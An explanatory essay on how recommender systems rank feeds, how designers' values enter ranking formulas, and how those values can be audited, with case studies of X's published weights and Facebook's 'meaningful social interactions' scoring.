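# How recommender systems carry their designers' values, and how those values can be audited

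## How a recommender system decides what to show

A recommender system is software that selects and orders items for a person from a larger collection, usually by predicting how that person will respond. Recommenders fill the main feeds of Facebook, Instagram, TikTok and X, choose the next video on YouTube, and suggest songs on Spotify and films on Netflix. Unlike a search engine, a recommender doesn't need a query, which gives the platform much more freedom over what to show. *Better Feeds* (Moehring, Cooper and colleagues, 2025), a guide for platforms and lawmakers, points out that a single service may run many recommenders, with one for the main feed and others for advertisements, comments, notifications or suggested accounts.

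Amazon built the first large and widely known online recommender in the late 1990s, and Netflix followed in 2000, according to Arvind Narayanan's *Understanding Social Media Recommendation Algorithms* (2023), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. Social networks adopted recommenders later. At first they mostly showed a chronological feed (posts from the accounts a user follows, newest first). Twitter, now X, began ranking its home feed in 2016. One argument for ranking was the volume of posts. Instagram reported that in 2016, before it introduced ranking, its users missed 70% of the posts in their feeds.

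The software makes a separate selection for each user, but its designers decide what counts as a good selection. "Designers" here includes the engineers, product managers, executives and owners who make that decision. The following example shows where their decisions enter the process. Suppose Ana posts a short video complaining about a closed bridge, and Ben, a stranger, opens the same app an hour later.

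### Gathering candidates

Before a recommender system builds a user's feed, the platform's moderation process removes items that break its rules. The system selects from the remaining items, called the pool. A news publisher's pool may hold only its own articles, while a social network accepts almost anything its users post without reviewing it first.

The pool can contain billions of items, too many to examine closely each time someone opens an app. *Building Human Values into Recommender Systems* (2022) describes how a fast, rough search first narrows the pool to candidates, typically a few hundred to a few thousand items that might suit the user. Bekavac and Mayer (2026) traced X's published code and found that it gathers about 1,700 candidates per request. Some come from accounts the user follows and some from accounts they don't.

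A common way to search is to represent every user and every item as a list of numbers called an embedding. The list works like a set of map coordinates, with hundreds of dimensions instead of two, and a machine-learning model arranges the map so that users lie close to items they are likely to respond to. *A Comprehensive Review on Harnessing Large Language Models* (2025) gives the rule in symbols. For a user u, the system keeps every item i for which

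sim(f_u, f_i) ≥ τ

where f_u and f_i are the two embeddings, sim measures how close they are, and τ (tau) is a threshold. Engineers set this stage to be generous, since a later stage can push an irrelevant candidate down the list but cannot recover a good one that the search missed. If no search retrieves Ana's video, Ben will not see it, however much he might have liked it.

This stage can be quite simple. Two engineers at Pinterest built the first version of its "Related Pins" feature in three weeks. Their program looked for images that users had saved to the same board, then applied a rough relevance score. *Related Pins at Pinterest* (2017) reports that the team tuned this score by hand while looking at example results.

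### Predicting a response

For each candidate, a model now estimates how Ben would react, such as how likely he is to like Ana's video, reply to it, share it, or watch it to the end. Ben has never seen the video, so the estimate is based mostly on other people's behavior. Narayanan reduces the logic of the major platforms to the question of how users similar to this one engaged with posts similar to this one. *Recommended Selves* (2026) calls such reasoning actuarial. An insurer similarly prices a new driver's policy from the record of comparable drivers, although the paper adds that the parallel is imperfect.

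The oldest approach is collaborative filtering, which predicts a person's taste from the behaviour of people with similar taste. Amazon's early version amounted to "customers who bought this also bought that". A more powerful version, matrix factorisation, became prominent after 2006, when Netflix released 100 million film ratings from half a million customers and offered a million dollars for the best improvement on its own predictions. The ratings form a table with a row for each customer and a column for each film. Most cells are empty because nobody has seen more than a small fraction of the catalogue. The method finds a short list of numbers for each customer (how much she cares about certain qualities) and another for each film (how much of those qualities it has), chosen so that multiplying the matching numbers and adding the results comes close to the known ratings. The same calculation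 then predicts the missing ratings. One of the qualities may turn out to correspond to comedy, but the method doesn't need that label or any information about genre.

Social platforms receive billions of posts in real time, so they could not use that method unchanged, and many now rely on embeddings. Their main source of data is still users' behaviour. Platforms also use whom a user follows, the user's age, language and location, and the content of the post, but these matter most when a user or a post is new. After that, the behavioural record far outweighs them. Narayanan calculates that someone who spends an hour a day on TikTok for four years, skipping half the videos, leaves more than half a million records.

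A recommender system's predictions about any one person are often wrong. Narayanan reported in 2023 that users on most platforms engaged with fewer than 1% of the posts recommended to them, and users on TikTok with a little over 5%. The predictions are much more accurate in aggregate, and a platform with a very large audience can gain a lot from a small statistical edge.

### Turning predictions into a score

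The predictions do not yet put the posts in order. A post that Ben would probably like and a post that he would probably argue with are different things, and something has to settle which goes first. That is the job of the ranking score, which in its general form is

S = w1·p1 + w2·p2 + ... + wn·pn

Each p is the predicted probability that this user will respond to this post in one particular way. Each w is a weight that sets how much that kind of response counts. The system multiplies each probability by its weight, adds up the products, and sorts the candidates by the total.

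An invented example shows how the weights can change the ranking. The system is ranking Ana's complaint against a photograph of the same bridge at sunset. The model predicts a 20% chance that Ben will like the photograph and a 1% chance that he will reply to it. For the complaint, the chances are 8% and 4%. If a like has weight 1 and a reply has weight 2, the photograph scores 0.20 + 0.02 = 0.22 and the complaint scores 0.08 + 0.08 = 0.16, so the photograph comes first. If someone raises the reply weight to 10 and the predictions stay the same, the photograph scores 0.30 and the complaint scores 0.48, so the complaint comes first.

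The p in the formula is a forecast about Ben, not a count of what other users have done, so a post with a million likes can still score badly for him. Weights can be negative, as they are on X (2026) for the predicted chance that a user will block, mute or report. Real scores often also include terms unrelated to the user's reaction, such as a rating of the source's credibility.

Some newer systems have no such list of weights. In the design that Moehring and colleagues describe, a neural network produces the score directly. Designers still exercise judgement, but they do so before training, by writing rules that assign a value to each kind of past behaviour. The network then learns to predict that value.

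Most of the responses in the formula are forms of engagement, meaning recorded user behaviour such as clicks, likes, replies, shares and viewing time. Companies have broader aims, including revenue, satisfied users and perhaps some civic purpose, but the software can't use these directly to decide whether Ben should see Ana's video at a given moment. It uses engagement as a stand-in because every post shown produces an immediate record of what the user did. *Building Human Values into Recommender Systems* defines engagement as behaviour "thought to correlate with value" to users, the platform or others, which leaves open how good the correlation is.

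### Filtering and final assembly

Filters run before and after scoring. They drop posts that Ben has already seen, posts past a certain age, posts from people he has blocked, and posts that a classifier has labelled as spam or violence. The system may also scale a score down after the sum, for instance because Ben does not follow Ana.

So far the software has scored each post on its own. The last step, re-ranking, compares the remaining posts with each other. If one author's posts fill the top six places, the system spreads them out or swaps some for other material. It then adds advertisements, suggested accounts and other modules (Bekavac and Mayer count about twenty on X) before Ben sees the feed.

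### How a change gets accepted

Designers adjust these systems constantly and usually decide whether to keep a change by A/B testing. The company randomly assigns some users to the current version, A, and others to the altered version, B. It then compares the two groups on a chosen metric, such as the share of users who open the app on a given day. Because the groups are random, a difference too large to be chance must come from the change.

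*Building Human Values into Recommender Systems*, which draws on its authors' experience inside large platforms, describes a typical sequence. A team picks a metric, builds a change, tests it on stored data, runs an A/B test on a small group, and then extends the change to more users while monitoring the results. The results often conflict. For example, a change that makes a news feed more politically diverse may also lower engagement, and people inside the company then negotiate how much of one to give up for the other. If the company keeps the change, the team may set a "guardrail", a limit on how much later changes can reduce the gain.

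A/B testing is sound, but only for a narrow question. Few tests run for six months, so they tend to miss slow effects. Narayanan notes that Facebook did run one long test on notifications, which found that sending more of them raised engagement at first but lowered it over a year. Harm to a whole society is even harder to detect. If a feed damages an election, the result affects people in both groups, so comparing them may not reveal the harm.

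### Where people choose

At every stage, then, somebody has settled something that the software could not settle for itself.

| Point in the process | What designers decide |
|---|---|
| Moderation | Which rules take an item out of the pool |
| Gathering candidates | Where to search, how many posts to take from each source, how close a match must be |
| Prediction | Which responses to forecast, and which records to learn from |
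| Scoring | How much each response counts, and whether it counts for or against a post |
| Filtering and assembly | How old a post may be, how much variety a feed needs, where advertisements go |
| Testing | Which metric decides, how long a test lasts, what losses are acceptable |

Some of these decisions follow long debate, and others are defaults that nobody revisited. Bekavac and Mayer note that X can use different settings for different experimental groups, so two people may be using differently tuned versions of the algorithm on the same day. Although engineers choose the settings, Narayanan thinks they have very little control over the effects of their systems, because users and creators adapt to whatever the formula rewards.

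Two questions follow. Whose values do these choices express? And how can anyone tell, especially from outside the company?

### Amplification, and the need for a baseline

Much of the public argument over the second question turns on the word "amplification": the complaint that an algorithm amplifies outrage, or one political party. Stray, Thorburn and Bengani (2022), in *What Will “Amplification” Mean in Court?*, ask the obvious thing, which is "amplified relative to what?" Amplification is how much more exposure a kind of content gets under a ranking algorithm than under some stated baseline. As a percentage,

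amplification = (share in the ranked feed ÷ share in the baseline − 1) × 100

If a topic fills 30% of the ranked feed and 20% of a chronological feed, the ranking amplifies it by 50%. Zero means no difference, and a negative figure means the ranking gives the topic a smaller share. If the same topic makes up 10% of all posts on the platform, its amplification relative to that baseline is 200%. And if last year's version of the algorithm gave the topic 40% of the feed, the new version has cut its share by 25%. All three figures are correct, so a critic and a company spokesman could each cite a different one without saying anything false.

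Researchers have chosen different baselines. Huszár, Belli and colleagues (2021), in *Algorithmic Amplification of Politics on Twitter*, had an unusually good one because Twitter had kept a random control group of nearly two million daily active accounts on a chronological feed. *Auditing Political Exposure Bias* (2024) instead compared what left- and right-leaning test accounts saw on X with what politically balanced ones saw. Its figures therefore describe how exposure varies with a user's leaning and are not directly comparable with the 2021 figures.

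The formula used to measure amplification also affects which accounts appear most amplified. *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (2023) subtracts the number of an account's posts in chronological timelines from the number in ranked ones. By that measure, an account that goes from 100 appearances to 150 is amplified far more than one that goes from 1 to 3, although the smaller account has the larger percentage increase (200% compared with 50%). EU DisinfoLab (2025), a research group that studies disinformation, still found "amplification" poorly defined across universities, civil society and industry.

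The chronological feed, the most popular baseline, is a very simple algorithm that somebody has to choose. It is popular partly because it seems to involve no algorithm. It favours accounts that post often. *Counterfactual assessment of social media interventions by separating exposure from engagement* (2026) models it by making each followed account's visibility proportional to how much that account posts. If Ben follows ten accounts, nine of which post once a day while the tenth posts eleven times, the tenth takes up 55% of his feed, whether or not he likes it. The feed also has no defence against spam. Stray and his co-authors point out that a designer at Facebook must also decide whether "everything, newest first" includes posts from groups the user has joined, or posts on which friends have commented. On YouTube or Spotify, a list of every new upload would be useless as a feed, and therefore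 a poor baseline.

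## What it means for a system to have values, and whose they are

Software wants nothing, and a weight in a ranking score is only a number, so it is odd to say literally that an algorithm is biased or a feed values outrage, as people often do. Philosophers of technology have argued for decades about whether such statements describe something in the machine or loosely describe the people around it. The answer affects how an auditor should work. If only people have values, she needs to interview engineers and read their memos, but if a design can carry values by itself, she can learn a good deal from the feed without knowing what anyone intended.

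### The neutrality thesis

The value-neutrality thesis holds that only the uses of artefacts, the things people make, can be good or bad. Someone can use the same hammer to build a cradle or break a window. The philosopher Joseph Pitt defended the thesis in *“Guns Don’t Kill, People Kill”; Values in and/or Around Technologies* (2014). Pitt accepts that people act on their values when they design things, but he denies that those values end up inside the product. Someone who inspects a bridge finds stone and steel at a certain height, but nothing that could be called a value. A large project also involves many people who want different things, so it is unclear whose values the object would contain.

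An auditor who reads a recommender's code may discover that a reply has a weight of 10, but she won't find the reason for it there. An engineer could have chosen 10 in the belief that conversation is good or that quarrels are profitable, or copied it from an older project.

The word "use" creates a problem for the neutrality thesis. The owner of a hammer decides what to do with it, but Ben doesn't direct the recommender, which has selected his posts before he touches the screen. In the sense the thesis needs, the recommender's user is mostly the company, which runs it on Ben and millions of others for its own purposes. So even someone who accepts the thesis must attribute the values to the people who operate the software, and cannot conclude that people like Ben are solely responsible for what the feed contains.

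### Winner's bridges

In *Do Artifacts Have Politics?* (1980), the political theorist Langdon Winner took the opposite position, claiming that a thing's design can settle a political question before anyone uses it. He used "politics" to mean arrangements of power and authority among people.

Winner's best-known example is the roughly two hundred low bridges over the parkways of Long Island. Some had as little as nine feet of clearance at the kerb, too low for twelve-foot buses. Winner relied on Robert Caro's 1974 biography of Robert Moses, the official who built the roads. According to Caro, Moses ordered low bridges to keep buses out. White families with cars could drive to the new public park at Jones Beach, but poor and Black New Yorkers, who mostly used public transport, could not get there by bus. If the story is true, the bridges kept people out long after Moses lost his power, without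 anyone having to make a new decision to exclude them.

Joerges (1999), in *Do Politics Have Artefacts?*, disputed the history. He found that Caro's evidence for the motive rested on two interviews, one given almost half a century after the event. He also pointed out that Black visitors could reach Long Island's beaches by other routes. Most importantly, American parkways generally barred buses and lorries, and Joerges knew of only one exception, the road from Washington to Mount Vernon, so Moses could hardly have admitted buses even if he had wanted to.

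The planning historian Thomas Campanella then compared the original bridges on Moses's Southern State Parkway with those on other parkways of the period in *The True Measure of Robert Moses (and His Racist Bridges)* (2017). The Southern State bridges averaged 2.73 metres of clearance, against 3.08 and 3.13 metres on comparable roads, according to figures quoted in Braverman's *The low-down on Robert Moses and the Southern State* (2017). Campanella agreed with Joerges that the ban on buses had nothing to do with racial discrimination, according to NYC Urbanism's *Robert Moses' Low Parkway Bridges*.

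These measurements weaken one of Joerges's arguments, because they suggest that parkway custom did not require such low bridges. They don't explain why Moses's engineers built them that way. The ban already kept buses off the road, so low bridges would have added little, unless Moses wanted a barrier that later officials could not remove as easily as they could repeal a rule.

Winner's argument does not depend on the Moses example. His article also describes the mechanical tomato harvester, which researchers at the University of California developed from the late 1940s. It cut costs by five to seven dollars a ton, but each machine cost more than $50,000, so only very large farms could use it. The number of tomato growers in California fell from about 4,000 in the early 1960s to about 600 in 1973, and by the late 1970s mechanisation had eliminated an estimated 32,000 jobs. Winner knew of nobody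 who thought this was a plot. Public research had favoured large farms for decades, so it naturally produced a machine that suited them.

A recommender is more like the harvester than the bridges, because a ranking formula can favour some people at the expense of others even if nobody at the company intended it. In his preface to the second edition of *The whale and the reactor* (2020), Winner stood by the bridge story and noted that people now discuss the algorithms of internet platforms in similar terms.

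### Three sources of bias

In 1996, Batya Friedman and Helen Nissenbaum defined a computer system as biased if it systematically and unfairly discriminates against some people in favour of others. This definition excludes a glitch that hides one post, which is not systematic, and a filter that demotes spammers, which is systematic but not unfair.

One of their cases was a ranking of flights. In the 1980s, travel agents in the United States booked flights through reservation systems owned by American Airlines and United Airlines. The software favoured journeys in which a single airline flew every leg. A traveller from Phoenix to London who changed planes in New York would therefore see American's transatlantic flight above British Airways', although the change was equally inconvenient either way. This seemingly reasonable rule pushed down foreign airlines because they flew few routes within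 the United States.

Friedman and Nissenbaum sorted biases by origin. A *pre-existing* bias is present in society, or in a designer's own outlook, before the system exists. Suppose viewers tend to skip videos by people with Ana's regional accent. The model learns this pattern from their viewing history and gives her video a low score, although nobody at the company has an opinion about accents. A designer's preferences can also enter the system, for instance through a list of "credible" news sources that contains only the papers the team reads.

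A *technical* bias comes from the limits of the technology or from the way designers translate a human judgement into a calculation. A feed has to put something first, and people look at the first item more than the tenth. A model trained on clicks can therefore rate a post highly because of its position rather than its quality. Posts that started near the bottom then get few clicks and stay there.

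An *emergent* bias appears after release, when the users or their circumstances no longer match what the designers planned for. For example, an app for college friends might give weight to replies as a sign of closeness. If ten years later it has millions of users, and most replies come from strangers arguing about politics, the same weight will promote quarrels.

These distinctions help show whose values a feed carries. The list of credible papers reflects the designers' own taste. The accent penalty came from viewers, and the advantage of the top position came from the screen layout and the way the model learns. However, responsibility can shift. Once someone at the company notices that the reply weight promotes quarrels, leaving it in place is a decision. The categories can also be hard to apply from outside. Ana's video might sit at the bottom of the feed because of her accent, its starting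 position or both, and the ranking would look the same in each case.

### Values by intention and values by effect

Ibo van de Poel, a Dutch philosopher, has tried to state exactly when a technology embodies a value. On the account he developed with Peter Kroes, an artefact embodies a value if two conditions hold:

1. its designers designed it for that value;
2. its proper use is conducive to that value.

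The conditions must also be connected, so that the artefact serves the value *because* its designers built it to do so. A sea dike embodies safety, since engineers build dikes for that purpose and dikes hold back floods. A bread knife can kill, but it does not embody killing, because nobody designed it for that. A badly made pacemaker does not embody well-being, because it fails to serve the patient's well-being even though its makers meant it to.

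Van de Poel distinguishes the intended value, which designers aim for, from the embodied value, which they aim for and successfully build in. Both can differ from the realised value, which is what results in practice. For example, one crash in freak conditions does not show that a car's design is unsafe.

He raises a recommender as a hard case for his own theory. Suppose a system meant to serve customers regularly shows them only material they already agree with. Because nobody intended this, his theory implies that the system does not embody the resulting disrespect or untruth, which he concedes might seem mistaken. He answers that designers acquire a duty to redesign a system once its harm becomes systematic. If they do nothing, the system fails to embody a good value, which he thinks is more accurate than saying it embodies a bad one.

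In *How Do Technological Artefacts Embody Moral Values?* (2020), Michael Klenk rejects the view that an artefact's values depend on its designers' intentions. On that view, outsiders often cannot know what the values are, and, as Klenk reads it, the values cannot change. He bases his own account on affordances, a term from psychology for the actions that an object makes possible. Artefacts "make certain actions likelier given the circumstances", and they embody values because people have reason to value these affordances. An affordance depends on both the artefact and its surroundings.

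This view risks giving artefacts too many values. A bread knife makes stabbing easier, so it would seem to embody violence. One way to fix this is to grade affordances by how strongly they encourage an action. The knife only permits stabbing, while a video app that automatically starts the next clip pushes viewers to keep watching.

The two accounts give different results for a feed built to maximise viewing time. A company might order such a feed because longer viewing sells more advertising and because its managers sincerely believe that people watch what they enjoy. Average viewing might then rise, along with the number of people who are still watching at two in the morning and wish the next day that they had slept.

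On van de Poel's account, if revenue counts as a value, the feed embodies its pursuit, because its designers built it to earn revenue and it does. The feed also embodies enjoyment if people enjoy the extra minutes they spend on it, but if they mostly regret them, it resembles the pacemaker. It doesn't embody harm to sleep, because nobody designed it for that, though the managers may be at fault for not fixing it.

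Klenk starts from what the feed makes more likely. It makes someone lying in bed with her phone more likely to stay awake, which she has reason to avoid, so the feed embodies something bad for her whatever the managers believed. The same feed may be harmless for a commuter with ten minutes to fill. If the phone's manufacturer adds a midnight cut-off, the feed's values can change even if the ranking code does not.

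Much of this disagreement comes from the two accounts' different purposes. Van de Poel wants to preserve the difference between what designers achieved and what merely happened, which matters for praise and blame. Klenk wants a description that outsiders can check. "Embedded value" here means a standard of what is good or important that a system's design makes it favour, whether or not anyone intended it. By that definition, the imaginary feed clearly embeds the value that more watching is better. Showing whether the designers believe this would take separate evidence.

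### Is the feed only a mirror?

Defenders of recommenders often avoid these distinctions by calling the feed a mirror. They argue that the system shows people what they and others like them have chosen to watch, so anyone who dislikes the feed should blame the public.

What a recommender system shows does depend partly on its users. Ana and Ben use the same app with the same formula, and their feeds differ largely because their behaviour differs. If a town's residents love football, their feeds will fill with it even if the engineer who designed the formula has never heard of the sport.

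But users leave many kinds of trace, and some of these conflict. Suppose a thousand people see each of three videos about Ana's bridge, with the following invented results.

| Video | Average viewing time | Viewers who liked it | Viewers who later called it worth their time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A shouting match at the council meeting | 50 seconds | 4% | 25% |
| The bridge at sunset | 8 seconds | 20% | 40% |
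| How to get round the closure | 30 seconds | 6% | 70% |

A feed ranked by viewing time puts the shouting match first, one ranked by likes puts the sunset first, and one ranked by the survey puts the detour first. All three rankings draw on the behaviour of the same thousand people, but the designers decided which behaviour counted as a good result.

YouTube's engineers have had to choose which behavior to treat as a record of what viewers want. *Mapping Value(s) in AI* (Rieder, Gordon and Sileno, 2023) follows the platform's recommender through papers that its engineers published. In the 2016 paper, the engineers preferred viewing time to click rate because counting clicks rewarded "clickbait", videos that attract a click and then disappoint. If a viewer clicked on a misleading title and left after five seconds, they could treat either the click or the early exit as a record of what she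 wanted. By 2019 the engineers were also separating engagement, such as clicking on a video, from satisfaction, such as liking it.

The mirror argument also assumes that people's behaviour reveals what they want. Rieder and colleagues compare this assumption, common in the field, to "revealed preference", which the economist Paul Samuelson proposed in 1938. The assumption holds fairly well for someone who buys the same bread each week, but less well for someone who stares at a car crash or keeps scrolling because she is too tired to stop.

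Another difficulty is that earlier rankings partly determine the record of behaviour, because Ben can respond only to what he sees. If the system never retrieves Ana's video for him, his record will contain no sign that he would have liked it, and a later model trained on that record will have no basis for recommending it to him.

The mirror argument is therefore incomplete. Users' behaviour explains much of why Ben's feed differs from Ana's under a single formula, but it can't explain why one formula shows Ben the shouting match and another shows him the detour, because Ben's behaviour is the same in both cases.

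### Values without a single author

Rieder and colleagues, who work in media studies, law and computer science, think it can be misleading to search for an owner of a system's values, whether among its designers or its users. They argue that designers' beliefs don't account for all of these values, because some emerge from the system's "dynamic coupling with its environment", meaning the continual adjustment between the software, its users, the available material and the business around it. They look for values in three layers.

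The outermost is the technical knowledge that engineers bring from textbooks, published papers and shared code. Early recommenders used very different methods. Grundy, in 1983, suggested novels by matching readers' traits, such as their tolerance for violence, with descriptions that people had assigned to each book. GroupLens, in 1994, relied on collaborative filtering and didn't use the content of the items. Many later systems followed GroupLens. An engineer who adopts its method today also adopts a view of what makes a recommendation good, perhaps without noticing that there was an alternative. Rieder and colleagues think this history partly explains why recommenders struggle with misinformation, since a method that doesn't use content can't be used to distinguish a true video from a false one.

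A system's values also come from local conditions, including the company's business and the laws that bind it. YouTube earned about $15 billion from advertising in 2019, which gave it a strong reason to want more viewing. When advertisers withdrew because of the videos their ads ran beside, the company changed both its policies and its technology. An American law on children's privacy led YouTube to mark some videos as made for children, and those videos became more likely to appear beside one another. The engineers who wrote the code for this were implementing a standard that Congress had set.

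The innermost layer is the working system, including its interface. When Rieder and colleagues wrote, viewers could tell YouTube they were not interested in a particular video, but could not make their subscription list the opening page. Viewers learn how much their judgement counts from such limits.

A shorter conference version of *Mapping Value(s) in AI* (2020) describes what appears in a feed as "a distributed accomplishment". If YouTube recommends a run of extreme political videos, this might reflect the company's own politics, but it might equally result from a hands-off policy combined with the fact that divisive videos attract more engagement. Rieder and colleagues consider it exceedingly difficult to determine whose values are at work in such a case.

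This view describes a large platform realistically, but it could become an excuse. If everyone contributed to a result, each contributor can blame the others. The three scholars partly answer this by observing that YouTube's engineers presumably know how their system broadly behaves. People who did not plan a pattern can still choose to keep it, and far fewer people can change the formula than contribute to its results.

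### What would show that a value is the designers' own

These views call for different evidence. Pitt's calls for evidence about people, such as emails, minutes and testimony. On his view, a skewed feed alone would prove nothing about anyone's values, just as a low bridge would not. Winner accepts evidence of a motive where it exists, as he did with Moses, but for the harvester he relies on the pattern of who gained and who lost. That pattern points to a long-standing bias in agricultural research, but it doesn't show that the inventors wanted small farms to fail.

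Friedman and Nissenbaum focus on finding where a bias came from. An auditor using their approach would ask whether the bias already existed in the data or the team, whether the technique introduced it, and whether it was present at release.

Van de Poel's standard is the most demanding. Suppose a company announces that its news feed promotes political diversity. An auditor would need evidence that the engineers designed for diversity and that the feed delivers it, and a reason to think the design explains the result. If readers get varied news only because that week's news happened to be varied, the feed doesn't embody the value. Klenk would be satisfied with evidence of what the feed makes people more likely to do, but that evidence is about the feed's values and doesn't show whether the designers share them.

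Rieder and colleagues would combine whatever sources are available, such as technical papers, financial reports, laws, the interface and recorded recommendations, rather than rely on any one. They borrow this method, called "encircling", from researchers who study secretive security agencies. They also use gaps in the material as evidence. For example, in 2015 YouTube removed a page it had published on the main parameters of its recommender.

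One counterfactual question combines many of these standards: would different designers, with the same users and data, have produced a different ranking? If so, the difference is due to the designers, and the mirror argument fails for that part of the result. Campanella's measurements come close to such a comparison. Bridges that other designers built on the same kind of road in the same period were 35 to 40 centimetres higher.

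If different teams would produce different feeds, the outcome depends on the designers, but this doesn't show that they cared about it, because a forgotten default can change a ranking as much as a conviction can. Similar feeds don't rule out the designers' influence either. Ten teams might produce nearly the same feed because the users left no other option, or because all ten learned from the same textbooks and answered to the same advertisers. In the second case, the value is a professional habit, and revealing it would require a comparison with designers who had learned a different idea of a good recommendation, not just with another company's engineers.

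A researcher can rank the same posts for the same users by two different rules to test the effect of the choice of rule. This doesn't test the effect of the people who chose it, since nobody can rerun YouTube's history with a different staff. The test is most reliable over a short period, because after some months under a new rule, people watch and post differently, and the users and the data are no longer the same.

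## What the ranking formula rewards

The weights express a judgement about what is good in numbers. Ana's complaint overtook the sunset photograph when a reply counted for 10. That figure was invented, but real platforms have used larger ones. Suppose a recommender predicts that a user has a 10% chance of liking post A and a 0.5% chance of replying to it. For post B, the chances are 4% and 2%. If a like and a reply each count for 1, A scores 0.10 + 0.005 = 0.105 and B scores 0.04 + 0.02 = 0.06, so A comes first. If a reply counts as much as 27 likes, A scores 0.10 + 0.135 = 0.235 and B scores 0.04 + 0.54 = 0.58, so B comes first.

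The figure of 27 comes from weights that Twitter published in 2023. Bekavac and Mayer note that, under the same weights, a reply counted as much as 150 likes if the post's author engaged with it.

The order of these two posts flips when the reply weight passes 4. Raising the weight from 5 to 27 would not change their order, although it would reorder other pairs. The weight is the same whatever the reply contains, so thanks, corrections and insults count equally.

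### How to read a weight

Twitter was the first major platform to publish its engagement formula, according to Arvind Narayanan's *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us?* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2023). He was glad that the formula gave a heavy negative weight to the predicted chance that a user would mark a post as unwanted, and that it apparently didn't use predictions of how long someone would pause over a post. Rewarding pauses, he argued, promotes material that people can't help staring at but would never choose to share.

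Slashdot's *X Open Sources Its Ranking and Filtering Algorithms* reported that X released a much larger body of code in August 2026, including its current weights. Social Media Today listed the main weights.

| Predicted action | Weight |
|---|---|
| Copying the post's link | 20 |
| Replying | 5 |
| Following the author | 4 |
| Reposting | 1 |
| Liking | 0.5 |
| Blocking the author | −31 |
| Tapping "not interested" | −43 |
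| Muting the author | −59 |
| Reporting the post | −234 |

JOPR's *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a walk through the code, explains that the weights in this table multiply predicted probabilities and also correct for how common each action is. Suppose a user has a 5% chance of liking a post and a 0.01% chance of reporting it. The like adds 0.5 × 0.05 = 0.025 to the score, and the report subtracts 234 × 0.0001 = 0.0234. The two nearly cancel because the report's large weight mostly makes up for its small probability. Some readers missed this when they divided 234 by 0.5 and concluded that one report cancels 468 likes. Muting may have nearly twice the penalty of blocking because X's users do it less often, so the table doesn't show that muting is morally worse.

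Other settings are harder to explain as corrections for rarity. When the author and the viewer follow each other, X raises the reply weight on the author's original posts from 5 to 20. Replies between mutual followers are presumably more common than replies to strangers, so a correction for rarity would lower the weight. The increase suggests that someone wanted more conversation between mutual followers.

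### Facebook's "meaningful social interactions"

The best-documented attempt to put a value into a ranking formula is Facebook's "meaningful social interactions" measure, or MSI, which gave points for different kinds of response. The company drew it up in December 2017, after users had begun commenting on, liking and resharing posts less. CNN's Rachel Metz, in *Likes, anger emojis and RSVPs* (2021), reconstructed the change from internal documents that Frances Haugen, a former employee, had disclosed to American regulators and Congress.

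Facebook publicly presented MSI as a change of priorities. It announced in January 2018 that the feed would favour posts from friends, family and groups. Adam Mosseri, who ran the News Feed, told CNN that the company was "slightly overvaluing how much time people spend on our platform" and undervaluing their interactions with each other.

Employees had a little over a month to decide the weights. They surveyed more than 69,000 people in five countries about which feedback was meaningful to give and receive. The answers depended more on who was interacting than on the type of interaction. Many people placed little value on having their posts reshared, which they saw as between the sharer and the sharer's friends.

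The team also used experiments in which some posts got a few more likes and others a few more comments, and predicted from the results how many more posts people would write. Unlike the survey, this measured what makes people post, whether or not they find it meaningful. A company would want to know this if its users were posting less.

For the first half of 2018, the team settled on these points:

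| Interaction | Points |
|---|---|
| Like | 1 |
| Emoji reaction, or a reshare with no added text | 5 |
| Reply to an event invitation | 15 |
| "Significant" comment, message or reshare | 30 |

A comment counted as significant if it contained at least five different "tokens", which are roughly words. The system could then multiply the total by a figure for how close the two people were, such as 0.5 for members of the same group and 0.3 for strangers.

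By this rule, "You are a disgrace to this town" is a significant comment and "Congratulations!" is not. The closeness multiplier reflects the survey's main finding, but it cuts a stranger's long comment from 30 points to 9 and a stranger's like from 1 to 0.3, so between strangers a long comment is still worth 30 likes. Jenna Burrell of Data & Society, a research institute, pointed out that the document doesn't mention asking people about the content of posts or comments.

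During 2018, MSI improved most of the company's own measures, including interactions, daily users, revenue and time spent on the feed, even though Mosseri had presented it as a move away from valuing time. The evidence that it made people's lives better is much weaker. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) cites a Facebook survey of 100,000 people that found no difference in general well-being between users who had the MSI changes and a group that had gone without them for six months. In another internal test, the number of people reporting the highest level of satisfaction rose by 0.5%.

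Staff soon found that the formula also rewarded quarrels. In November 2018 a researcher at the company reported that links to BuzzFeed got more clicks when the comments under them were more negative, and that the same was true of 13 other popular publishers and sites. The researcher warned that some publishers would take advantage of this. An internal note from April 2019 recorded complaints from political parties in several European countries. One Polish party's social media team estimated that the change had shifted its posts from 50% negative to 80% negative.

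The parties had an interest in blaming Facebook for their own campaigning, and the Polish figure is one team's estimate. But the parties' account fits the incentive that a Facebook researcher had described five months earlier.

### Did Facebook reward anger?

Facebook added "love", "haha", "wow", "sad" and "angry" emoji reactions to the like button in 2016. According to the Haugen documents, its formula counted each of them as five likes from 2017. The Washington Post's *Five points for anger, one for a ‘like’* (2021) reports that the reason was commercial, since posts that drew many reactions tended to keep users engaged. Nieman Lab (2021) adds that choosing an emoji required an extra step, which Facebook treated as a sign that the post had made a stronger impression.

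An employee asked at the time whether the new weight would fill the feed with controversial posts. Another warned that it might let in more spam, abuse and clickbait, and was told, "It's possible." In 2019 the company's data scientists confirmed that posts drawing angry reactions were disproportionately likely to contain misinformation, toxicity and low-quality news.

*Let Me Rewrite That For You*, an article on the technology blog Techdirt, objects that the Post's headline and graphic suggest the company deliberately favoured anger over happiness, when "love" also earned five points. "Angry" was the least used of the five reactions, so the rule gave out more points in total for love than for anger. Some replies were worth up to 30 likes, so the reactions were far from the largest term in the formula.

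This is a good objection to any claim that Facebook set out to promote anger, but it doesn't show that the weight was harmless. A ranking compares individual posts, so a reaction that is rare across the platform can still affect the order if it is common on a certain kind of post. Suppose a user has a 2% chance of liking a misleading political story and a 3% chance of reacting angrily to it, and a 10% chance of liking a friend's holiday photograph and a 1% chance of giving it a "love". If a like counts for 1 point and every other reaction for 5, the story scores 0.02 + 0.15 = 0.17 and ranks above the photograph, which scores 0.10 + 0.05 = 0.15. If "angry" counts for zero, the story's score drops to 0.02 and it ranks below the photograph.

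Facebook first tried to deal with such posts by demoting them. If a classifier judged a post to be bad, the system could cut its score in half. This worked on most posts, but a few had scores as high as a billion, and half a billion was still enough to reach the top of the feed. One employee called "civic demotions not working" a "scary thought."

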